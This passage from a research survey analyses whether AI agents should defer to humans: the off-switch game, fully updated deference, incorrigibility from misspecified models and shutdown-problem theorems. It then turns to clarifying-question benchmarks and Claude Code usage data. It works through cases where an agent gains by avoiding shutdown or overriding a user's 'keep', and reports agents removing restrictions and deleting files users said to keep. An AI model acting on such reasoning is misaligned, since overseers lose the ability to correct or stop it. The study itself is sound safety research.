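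The last rule in the table does allow some influence. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The agent may therefore encourage either career. To apply this rule, the agent must know every version of Taylor that it could bring about. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the agent knows this and how each action changes the person. A real agent would have to learn both, partly by asking Taylor questions that might influence the choice.

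## Whether deferring to the human stays rational as the agent grows confident

An agent that asks Taylor a question still decides what to do with the answer. People usually want more control than that over a capable agent, such as a veto over its plans or an off switch. Deference means letting the person decide, or accepting their veto, when the agent could act on its own estimate of what they want. An agent that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to defer, because the person knows more about their own preferences, but that reason may weaken as the agent learns them.

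### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it continue or switches it off. Both of them receive the same payoff:

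| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A human who knows U and chooses sensibly lets the robot continue only when the action is worth something, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides alone gets max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

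Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. In the file example, where U is +10 or −90 and p is 5%, the gain is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. This equals the value of a perfect answer, because a veto from a user who knows their own preferences perfectly answers the question of whether to delete the files.

The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, but with a perfect human it never disappears. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with a robot assistant considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. If the robot believes the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, the expected value is 10 for booking and 18 for proposing it. If the range is −10 to 90, the robot is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and the expected value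 is 40 for booking and 40.5 for proposing it.

Waiting helps only because the human's choice is linked to U. If a coin toss decided whether the tidying agent could proceed, waiting would be worth 2.5 and deleting at once would be worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat a person reaching for the off switch, unlike a lightning strike, as evidence that its plan is wrong.

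### What the result assumes

The guarantee needs all of the following:

- The robot's only aim is the human's utility, and its beliefs about that utility correctly reflect its evidence.
- The human knows what the action is worth and never chooses wrongly.
- The human's choice is the robot's only source of further information.
- Waiting is free and changes neither the human's preferences nor the value of the action.
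- There is only one decision.
- The robot will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

Later proofs need similar conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, an assistance agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the human never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better, and that the agent knows everything the human observes.

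Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. Neth sets out the version that I. J. Good published in 1967. Let e stand for something the agent might observe before choosing an action f. Then

Σ P(e) max over f of EU(f | e) ≥ max over f of EU(f)

An agent that looks first expects to do at least as well as one that doesn't, because whatever it sees, it can still take the action it would have taken without looking. It expects to do better if at least one possible observation would change its choice.

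Good's theorem also requires that the agent maximise expected utility, that learning carry no penalty and not change the agent's options or utilities, and that the agent be certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that capable agents will meet the last condition. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real agent can at best approximate it, and a sensible agent will also allow for faults in its own machinery. If an agent sees any chance that it will update wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. The argument removes the theorem's guarantee but does not show how often such situations arise.

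Designers may not want an agent that maximises expected utility. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. Worst-case planning, which kept the robot in Lavaland away from the lava, has this effect in the file example. Suppose the user occasionally approves or refuses a deletion by mistake. The worst case of proposing the deletion is a mistaken approval, at −90, and the worst case of leaving the files alone is 0, so the agent leaves them alone without asking. This does little harm. But suppose that leaving the files in place would cause a crash that destroys results worth 200. The worst case of proposing the deletion is now a mistaken refusal, at −200, while the worst case of deleting at once is −90, so the agent deletes the files without asking.

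### How quickly a fallible human loses the agent's deference

People misread questions and press the wrong button. Suppose the user decides wrongly 5% of the time, whether or not they care about the files, and the agent treats the decision as binding. If the user doesn't care, deferring costs the agent 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, because one proposal in twenty meets a mistaken refusal. If the user does care, deferring saves 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. Deferring therefore beats deleting at once when

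85.5p > 0.5(1 − p)

Deferring is worthwhile only if the probability p that the user cares is above about 0.58%, which is odds of 1 to 171. At p = 5%, deferring still gains 3.8.

The agent also learns from experience. Suppose the user has already approved the deletion of other folders, and each of those approvals was three times as likely from a user who doesn't care about this folder as from one who does. Every approval then divides the odds by three:

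| Past approvals | Odds that the user cares | Gain from deferring to a user who never errs | Gain from deferring to a user who errs 5% of the time | Chance that the user cares after a "keep" from the fallible user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 to 57 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 171 | 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 to 513 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 3.6% |

After two approvals, the agent is indifferent between asking and deleting without asking, and after a third, deleting without asking is better. If each proposal also carries an interruption penalty of 1, as in the earlier stopping rule, one approval is enough.

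A "keep" multiplies the odds that the user cares by 19, since users who care say it 95% of the time and the others 5%. After three approvals, this is no longer enough to justify leaving the files, because it raises p to only 3.6%, well below the 10% at which deleting and leaving are equally good. The agent concludes that the user said "keep" by mistake. If it were free to overrule the user, it would delete the files anyway, with an expected utility of 6.4.

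Good's theorem still holds here, because an answer the agent may ignore never has negative value. But an agent that defers has to follow the answer even when it thinks the answer is wrong. Neth makes the same distinction between valuing information and deferring. In the hotel example with the range of −10 to 90, booking without asking is better if the robot mishears more than about 1.2% of Alice's replies.

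These figures are based on the assumption that a refusal is final. In practice, the agent could propose the deletion again next week, so a mistaken refusal might only delay it briefly. If that delay counts as a loss of 1 and the user's second answer is independent of the first, the limit falls to odds of about 1 to 1,100, and the agent needs a fourth approval before it does better by acting alone. Asking again can correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken deletion, so the option to do so favours deferring for longer.

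Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a different pattern of mistakes, in which people err less when more is at stake. The human lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β makes the user wrongly refuse 5% of harmless deletions, the same user will almost never approve the loss of files they want. Yet the limit barely moves, from 1 to 171 to 1 to 180. Nearly all the cost of deferring comes from mistaken refusals when little is at stake, and the user makes as many of those as before. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model beyond this particular pattern.

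If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's judgment, and the second is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random. The first term vanishes as σ approaches zero, so a robot that is certain of U should defer only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants.

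Sometimes a confident agent is right not to defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a bad idea.

Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain. In the researchers' simulations, this strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot served its users best when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

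### Fully updated deference

Critics argue that an uncertain agent will stop deferring once it has learned what it can, an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation MIRI to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

The objection is that the off-switch game leaves out an option. An uncertain agent might accept being switched off because the human knows something it doesn't. But it could also stay on, learn what the human knows by watching, and then act on that knowledge itself. If the agent is the better planner, it will expect this to go better than a shutdown. If any uncertainty remains after it has learned everything it can, it will average over it, as it does with any uncertainty it can't resolve.

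The file example shows this if we add a log that records which projects use which files and is wrong 1% of the time. If p starts at 5%, an agent that follows the log expects 9.36, compared with 8.8 for one that defers to the fallible user. Consulting both adds nothing, because the agent should follow the log whenever the two disagree. If the user says "keep" but the log shows no use, p is 1% and the agent deletes the files. If the user says "delete" but the log shows that a project needs them, p is about 21% and the agent leaves them.

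The prospect of learning can affect an agent's incentives before it has learned anything. Suppose the log will be available tomorrow, but the user reaches for the off switch today. The agent treats this like a "keep", so p rises to 50%. Deleting the files now would be worth −40, so an agent that expected no log would accept the shutdown. But staying on until tomorrow and then following the log is worth 0.5 × 9.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.5, while being switched off is worth 0. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it has no idea whether the user cares about the files.

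Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of other information sources is an important limitation. They say that a robot with such sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Designers cannot easily keep the agent deferring to the human by making the human's behaviour uninformative. The agent would never finish learning, but it would also learn nothing from the human's decision to switch it off, so it would have no reason to respect that decision.

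It is less clear that the end of deference would be bad. If the log is that accurate, users get 9.36 on average when the agent follows it and 8.8 when they have the last word. The objection becomes serious when the agent's final conclusion is wrong, and critics doubt that anyone knows how to specify starting beliefs that would lead a very capable agent to the right one. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, unsure only about which colour that is. It would welcome questions about colour, but the answers would never teach it that people don't want the paperclips.

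### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

The original off-switch game gives the human all the information the robot has, but a capable agent may have read thousands of files that its user has never opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an agent can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

Their main example also involves deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The agent obtains some code to do the job, and only the agent knows whether it is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

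| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. The human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same replies as before, but the average payoff rises to 1.75. The human can also now infer from a request that the code is modern.

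In the example, the agent can fix the problem and leave the human in charge by reporting the type of code every time. The human can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But when the agent can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more makes it defer less in some of their games.

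An agent can also defer less when the human knows more. In a variant with three system versions, the agent always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the agent does best by running one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, so the human is better off by this measure. The researchers warn that a payoff function may leave out part of what a person wants, so an agent that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff could still be a concern. They don't know how often such games arise in practice.

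### Confidence that the agent has earned

If the agent has learned correctly, deferring less over time may be a benefit. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes this case with a model in which a person gives an order at every step. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and decides whether to obey the latest one. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the expected extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order.

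A robot with a correct model never expects to do worse than one that obeys blindly, and it can do better by disobeying some orders if the person sometimes gives poor ones. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot's estimate of the person's preferences approaches the truth, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person.

Simulations with ten possible actions and ten features followed this pattern, with the robot's advantage rising towards its maximum while its obedience fell. Less rational people had more to gain in the end, but their orders were weaker evidence, so the robot took longer to learn from them.

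The tidying agent gains its advantage in the same way. Suppose there are 514 folders, and the agent is right to put the odds that the user wants any given one at 1 to 513. If the agent deletes them all without asking, it destroys one folder that the user wanted, at a loss of 90. If it asks about each one, mistaken refusals leave about 26 useless folders in place, at a loss of 257. If people still prefer the second result, the −90 understates how much they mind losing a folder they want.

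Another defence of assistance is that preferences keep changing. A user who doesn't need a folder today may need it for a new project next month. If there is a 0.4% chance of such a change between one approval and the next, the odds never fall as low as 1 to 171, however many approvals the agent collects. An agent that stops asking also stops receiving approvals, so its uncertainty grows until it has to ask again. This defence only works if the agent knows that preferences change and roughly how often. If the agent could read about the new project in the user's calendar, it would again have less need to ask.

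### Confidence that comes from a wrong model

An agent can become just as confident when its model is misspecified, meaning that the possibilities it considers don't include the true objective or the true way people answer. More evidence then doesn't lead the agent to the truth.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming error makes a robot ignore human advice. The robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows the risky path's value and can advise the robot. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and believes the risky path is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that path whatever the person advises. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and the risky path is worth −50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since the robot can never gain more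 than 2, no advice can make it worth having.

Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky path. The switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot believes going on is better than stopping. This robot is uncertain about the objective, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But both possibilities it considers favour the risky path, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to the human.

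Milli and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they gave their robot the wrong set of features. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that only followed orders. A robot with irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. They therefore recommend erring towards a model that is too complex.

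In one of their examples, a robot refuses an order because its scoring rule cannot represent the preference behind it. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the robot scores each action by a weighted sum of its features. Whatever the weights, the middle action never scores higher than both of the others. If the actions were low, medium and high heating, a resident could order medium heating every day and this robot would never carry out the order.

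A broad set of possibilities therefore offers real but limited protection. Carey replies that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers will need shortcuts, and each one could introduce a mistake. Carey assumes such a mistake in his examples and does not estimate how likely it is, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which something else has already gone wrong.

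### Can the agent tell which kind of confidence it has?

Milli and colleagues designed a test for whether a robot's model of human preferences is missing features. Their robot has no starting beliefs and picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far. With the right features, such a robot should obey almost any first order. The robot obeys its first ten orders as a trial, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had come first. If the share it would have obeyed is clearly below one, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys every order from then on. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

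The test works because a wrong model often makes a person's orders look inexplicable. Carey describes an error that this kind of test misses, in which an agent's software records two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The agent correctly predicts that the person will choose the good one every time, then carries out the bad one when the trial period ends. On the user's disk, the software might record both archiving and deleting as "remove". The agent would watch the user archive a hundred folders, conclude that it understood the user completely, and delete the next hundred. If the good action were a shutdown, the agent would never shut down.

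An agent can therefore discover that its model is wrong when the model makes bad predictions. But if the model correctly predicts what people will do and misjudges what is good for them, the agent's evidence looks the same as it would if its confidence were justified. To catch that error, someone who doesn't share the agent's model has to look at what the agent does.

Designers can account for a doubt that the agent lacks. Consider a group of tidying agents that have each seen three approvals and put the odds at 1 to 513. Some are right about the odds, but others learned from folders that had nothing in common with the present one, so their true odds are still 1 to 19. Requiring deference loses about 0.33 per folder with an agent that is right about the odds and gains 3.8 with one that is wrong. If more than about 8% of the agents are wrong, the designers should make all of them defer, even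 though every agent calculates that it would do better without deferring.

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

The designers in that example need agents that defer even when their own estimates favour acting. Carey tried several ways of getting a robot with the sign error to accept a shutdown:

| Design | What it achieves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's code makes it obey a shutdown order | The person can advise the safe path and switch off any robot that ignores the advice, for an average of 0.9 | The faulty robot avoids the switch if another route exists |
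| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | The faulty robot shuts down | Working robots shut down too, so nobody gains anything |
| The robot gets the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing | The faulty robot accepts a shutdown if avoiding the switch costs it a little | The faulty robot avoids the switch if doing so earns it a little |

The third design is utility indifference. A robot might gain a little by avoiding the switch, for example if it could reuse the switch's parts. Designers could instead make the robot exactly indifferent at all times, but then its preferences would no longer determine what it does. If the person broke every tie, the robot would have to defer whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

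*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an alternative in which the agent behaves as if it will never be shut down. It then has no reason to prevent a shutdown, but it also has no reason to prepare for one. An agent that moves files between disks might delete the originals before checking the copies because it assumes it will always be there to finish the job.

General results suggest that these difficulties extend beyond Carey's examples. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems showing that, under seemingly innocuous conditions, agents that pursue goals competently will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even to their own detriment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. In these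 environments, the agent can either shut down and receive zero reward forever, or tamper with its reward to collect more than twice the normal maximum at every step.

The same paper proposes several separate reward functions in a strict order of priority. The agent first narrows its options to those that do best on safety, including its response to shutdown, and then picks among them by how well they do the task. Its confidence about the task no longer matters, since no amount of task reward can make up for a loss on safety. This makes the agent inflexible. If the top priority forbids deleting anything without approval, the agent on the full disk will lose a week's results while the user is asleep rather than delete the old folder, even if it is almost sure that nobody wants it. The designers must also state the safety priorities correctly, though these may be much easier to check than a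 complete account of what the user wants. Carey hopes for something similar, a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

Another option is to let the agent only make suggestions. The user then carries out every action, so the agent has no switch to avoid. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that even good suggestions can make the user worse off. In their example, a user can turn left for a sure 0.5, or turn right and face a second choice between +1 and −1. An inexperienced user turns left. The best plan is to turn right and then pick +1, so the assistant suggests both steps. But the user follows each suggestion only with probability α, and without help chooses at random at the second step. The average result is

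(1 − α)/2 + α²

which is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 0.5. The user sometimes takes the advice to turn right and then ignores the advice that would have made it worthwhile.

The researchers propose an assistant that estimates how often the user will accept its advice and what the user will do otherwise, and suggests the risky route only when the user is likely to follow it to the end. When users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions, this assistant did much better in a small simulated navigation task than one that suggested the best plan. It did worst when it greatly overestimated how often the user would listen. Even an agent that leaves every decision to the user therefore needs a good model of the user, and it can be overconfident about that model too.

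## Questions before and during the work of language-model agents

A language-model agent generates text, uses some of it as commands to tools such as a file system or a web browser, and continues from the results. It learns what people want in two stages. During training, developers collect people's judgements of its responses, which mostly show what people in general prefer. In use, the agent relies on the user's instructions and the answers to any questions it asks, which concern the job at hand. Asking can come before acting in either stage.

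### Learning a reward, then optimising it

The standard way to train a language model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a neural network that gives any response a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its responses score highly.

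In the usual formula, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses determine how likely a rater is to choose A:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The first two steps are an elicitation phase. Developers can repeat the whole cycle with new comparisons, but they normally keep the reward model fixed while training the policy against it.

This procedure produces one score for each response, not a probability distribution over what a particular user might want. Suppose raters compare deleting the old folder with leaving it alone, and each judges by their own preferences. If 20% of them care about the files, the other 80% choose deletion. The fitted score for deleting is then higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The model learns to delete even though deleting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, because the comparisons record which option each rater prefers but not how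 strongly.

A response that asked the user first would also lose to deletion by 80% to 20%, since raters who don't care about the files would rather skip the question. Yet asking is worth 7 after subtracting 1 for the interruption. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that RLHF discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions or hedging because it rewards single, highly rated responses.

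Developers can correct for this by telling raters to favour a question when a request is ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. A two-phase training process can therefore produce an agent that asks questions while it works.

### Questions and plans in deployed products

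Deep research, a feature of ChatGPT, searches for sources and writes a report. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says that the feature may ask clarifying questions before the research begins and that the user can edit its proposed plan. The version for developers separates the phases more strictly. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide warns that the research model starts work without asking for missing information, so a developer who wants clarifying questions has to add them as an earlier step.

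One user's account, *The UX of Deep Research* (2025), describes the same order in ChatGPT. The system usually asked its questions right after the request and never asked another during the research. OpenAI has since added a button that lets users add details without restarting, which LatestLY describes in *OpenAI Says Users Can Now Interrupt Long-Running Queries and Add New Context*. Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI release note from February, also mentions changing direction partway through. These features help only if the user notices that something is going wrong, and a user who is away won't know that the agent has just chosen between two readings of the request.

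A user who reads all of a plan before approving it answers many questions at once. But the plan covers only the choices that the agent foresaw. For example, an agent might propose deleting old videos to tidy up files without asking about the slideshow that uses them.

Coding agents often also ask for approval of individual actions. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent needs permission to run commands, edit files and read files outside the starting folder. Users can turn on automatic approval, which lets the agent take many steps alone, and they can stop it at any time. The code editor Cursor has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions and gives the agent a reason for any block, so the agent can try something safer. The company reports that this mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. Such checks can stop a dangerous command, but a generally safe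 command can still delete something the user wants.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

Researchers can test this by removing details from a complete task and giving them to a simulated user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did so with 500 issues from real software projects. A language model shortened each description, dropping details such as error messages and code. Agents then worked from the full description, the short one alone, or the short one with a simulated user who knew the missing details.

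When the prompt required agents to talk to the user, every model solved more issues than with the short description alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it could talk to the user, about 75 on average compared with 65 when it could not.

Agents rarely asked questions without encouragement. In a separate test, the researchers randomly gave each agent full or short descriptions and checked whether it asked anything in its first three turns. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the short descriptions. When the prompt called questions critical to success, this fell to 18%, and the agent asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. With the strongest encouragement,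 Llama asked about 94% of the short descriptions but also 93% of the full ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

Under the three-turn limit, an agent that investigates for longer before asking counts as silent. But some investigation is useful. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. When both had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

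In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from longer tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. Some of the tasks came from MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use software tools. The researchers selected tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve with full instructions in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing, it solved 47% of them without a user to ask and 78% when a simulated user could answer its questions.

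They also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user's time. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than without a user. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions in the supervisor's case added 8.9 points, less than half the gain per question in the executive's case. The agent asked fewer questions when the user was busier, roughly as a stopping rule would require, although nobody had given it a numerical value for the user's time.

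*Asking What Matters* (2026) studies a single round of clarification and sets aside when to ask. It measures how much different types of missing information affect success in software tasks, then uses the results to train an agent to ask more useful questions.

### Early answers and later questions

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer is worth at different times. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, prevented the agents from asking, and supplied the missing information at a fixed point instead. A point of 30%, for example, meant 30% of the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. Besides MCP-Atlas, they used code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro and office tasks from TheAgentCompany. The figures below show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

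| Missing information | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source or file, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source or file, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
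| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% point. The sample was small, so the fall from 78% to 50% represents just five of 18 combinations of task and model.

According to the abstract, an answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than no answer, but the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. Supplying the missing goal even at the 90% point raised success from 46% to 71%. An agent can often rewrite code before submitting it, which may explain part of the difference. Some of these tasks also took only one action when the agent had full instructions, so the "late" information arrived at the first action. On TheAgentCompany, the agents failed so often that the timing of the goal made no clear difference.

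These results support settling the goal early, but they don't show that an agent could have asked all its questions at the start. The researchers supplied exactly the right information, whereas a real agent must first realise what information it lacks.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested that ability with 300 programming and database tasks. Each had three to five gaps that tended to appear only as the agent explored. One task, for instance, was to count the quick pit stops in a set of races, with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

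In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the option to ask. The researchers designed the tasks to produce this effect, so the results don't measure how common such gaps are in ordinary work. But they show that a capable agent can miss most of its useful questions if it has to ask them all before looking at the data. An agent could still read the data during a separate elicitation phase, so the remaining problem is gaps that it can find only by changing something.

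Agents did much worse when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 91% of the database tasks with full information and 39% when it had to ask. No model solved more than about 9% of the software tasks in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives a best result of 12%. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking.

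Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a piece of missing information, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a reward at the end for the share of missing information it had found. Its questions improved, and it completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. This method requires a list of the missing information, which developers have only for tasks they prepared themselves.

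Gulati and colleagues also watched 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider these questions too late to make up for a missing goal, but they base this mainly on results from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, getting information about the goal earlier had not clearly helped.

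### How people use coding agents

Simulated users answer immediately and never get annoyed. Real users can also step in without waiting for a question. Anthropic studied how often its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask and how often people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user:

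| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
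| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The most common reason for stopping was a choice between approaches, and an agent may discover such a choice only after examining the problem. Some users also changed their requirements during the work, which Boutilier's model of a fixed utility function rules out.

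Experienced users relied less on approval in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% after 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. Monitoring works if people notice a mistake before it does lasting damage.

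Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8% seemed irreversible. That is about one action in 125, and a long job can involve hundreds of actions.

These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data measure how often people and agents interrupt each other, but not how many mistakes an earlier question would have prevented.

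Agents sometimes go beyond limits that the user has already set. Pu and colleagues found that some agents cut corners or removed restrictions in runs with missing information. The coding agent in TechRadar's story removed files that the user had said to keep. Such cases show that an instruction at the start may not constrain an agent throughout its work, so designers also need permissions that the agent cannot bypass. They don't show whether utility uncertainty would make an agent safer. The coding agent, for example, had nothing left to learn about which files to keep.

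### Learning and building at the same time

Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero, a method that trains an assistant to keep learning about the goal while it works. They tested it in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the person can see the plan. Both receive +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant cannot list them all and update their probabilities one by one.

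The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. It could build a house when it saw the plan, but it didn't help when the plan was hidden. Early in training, it placed most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own moves helped slightly, but the researchers warn that an assistant trained this way might stop the person from building so that it could earn the rewards itself.

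AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The new network looks at everything that has happened so far and makes four estimates:

- which moves the assistant should consider,
- how much reward is still to come,
- what the person will do next, and
- which type of block belongs at each position.

Before each move during training, the assistant simulates possible continuations and estimates the reward for each step as

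Σ P(θ | h′) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here θ is a possible plan, h′ is the history including the simulated step, s is the state, and a_H and a_R are the moves of the person and the assistant. A block with a 70% chance of being correct is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one with a 40% chance is worth −0.2.

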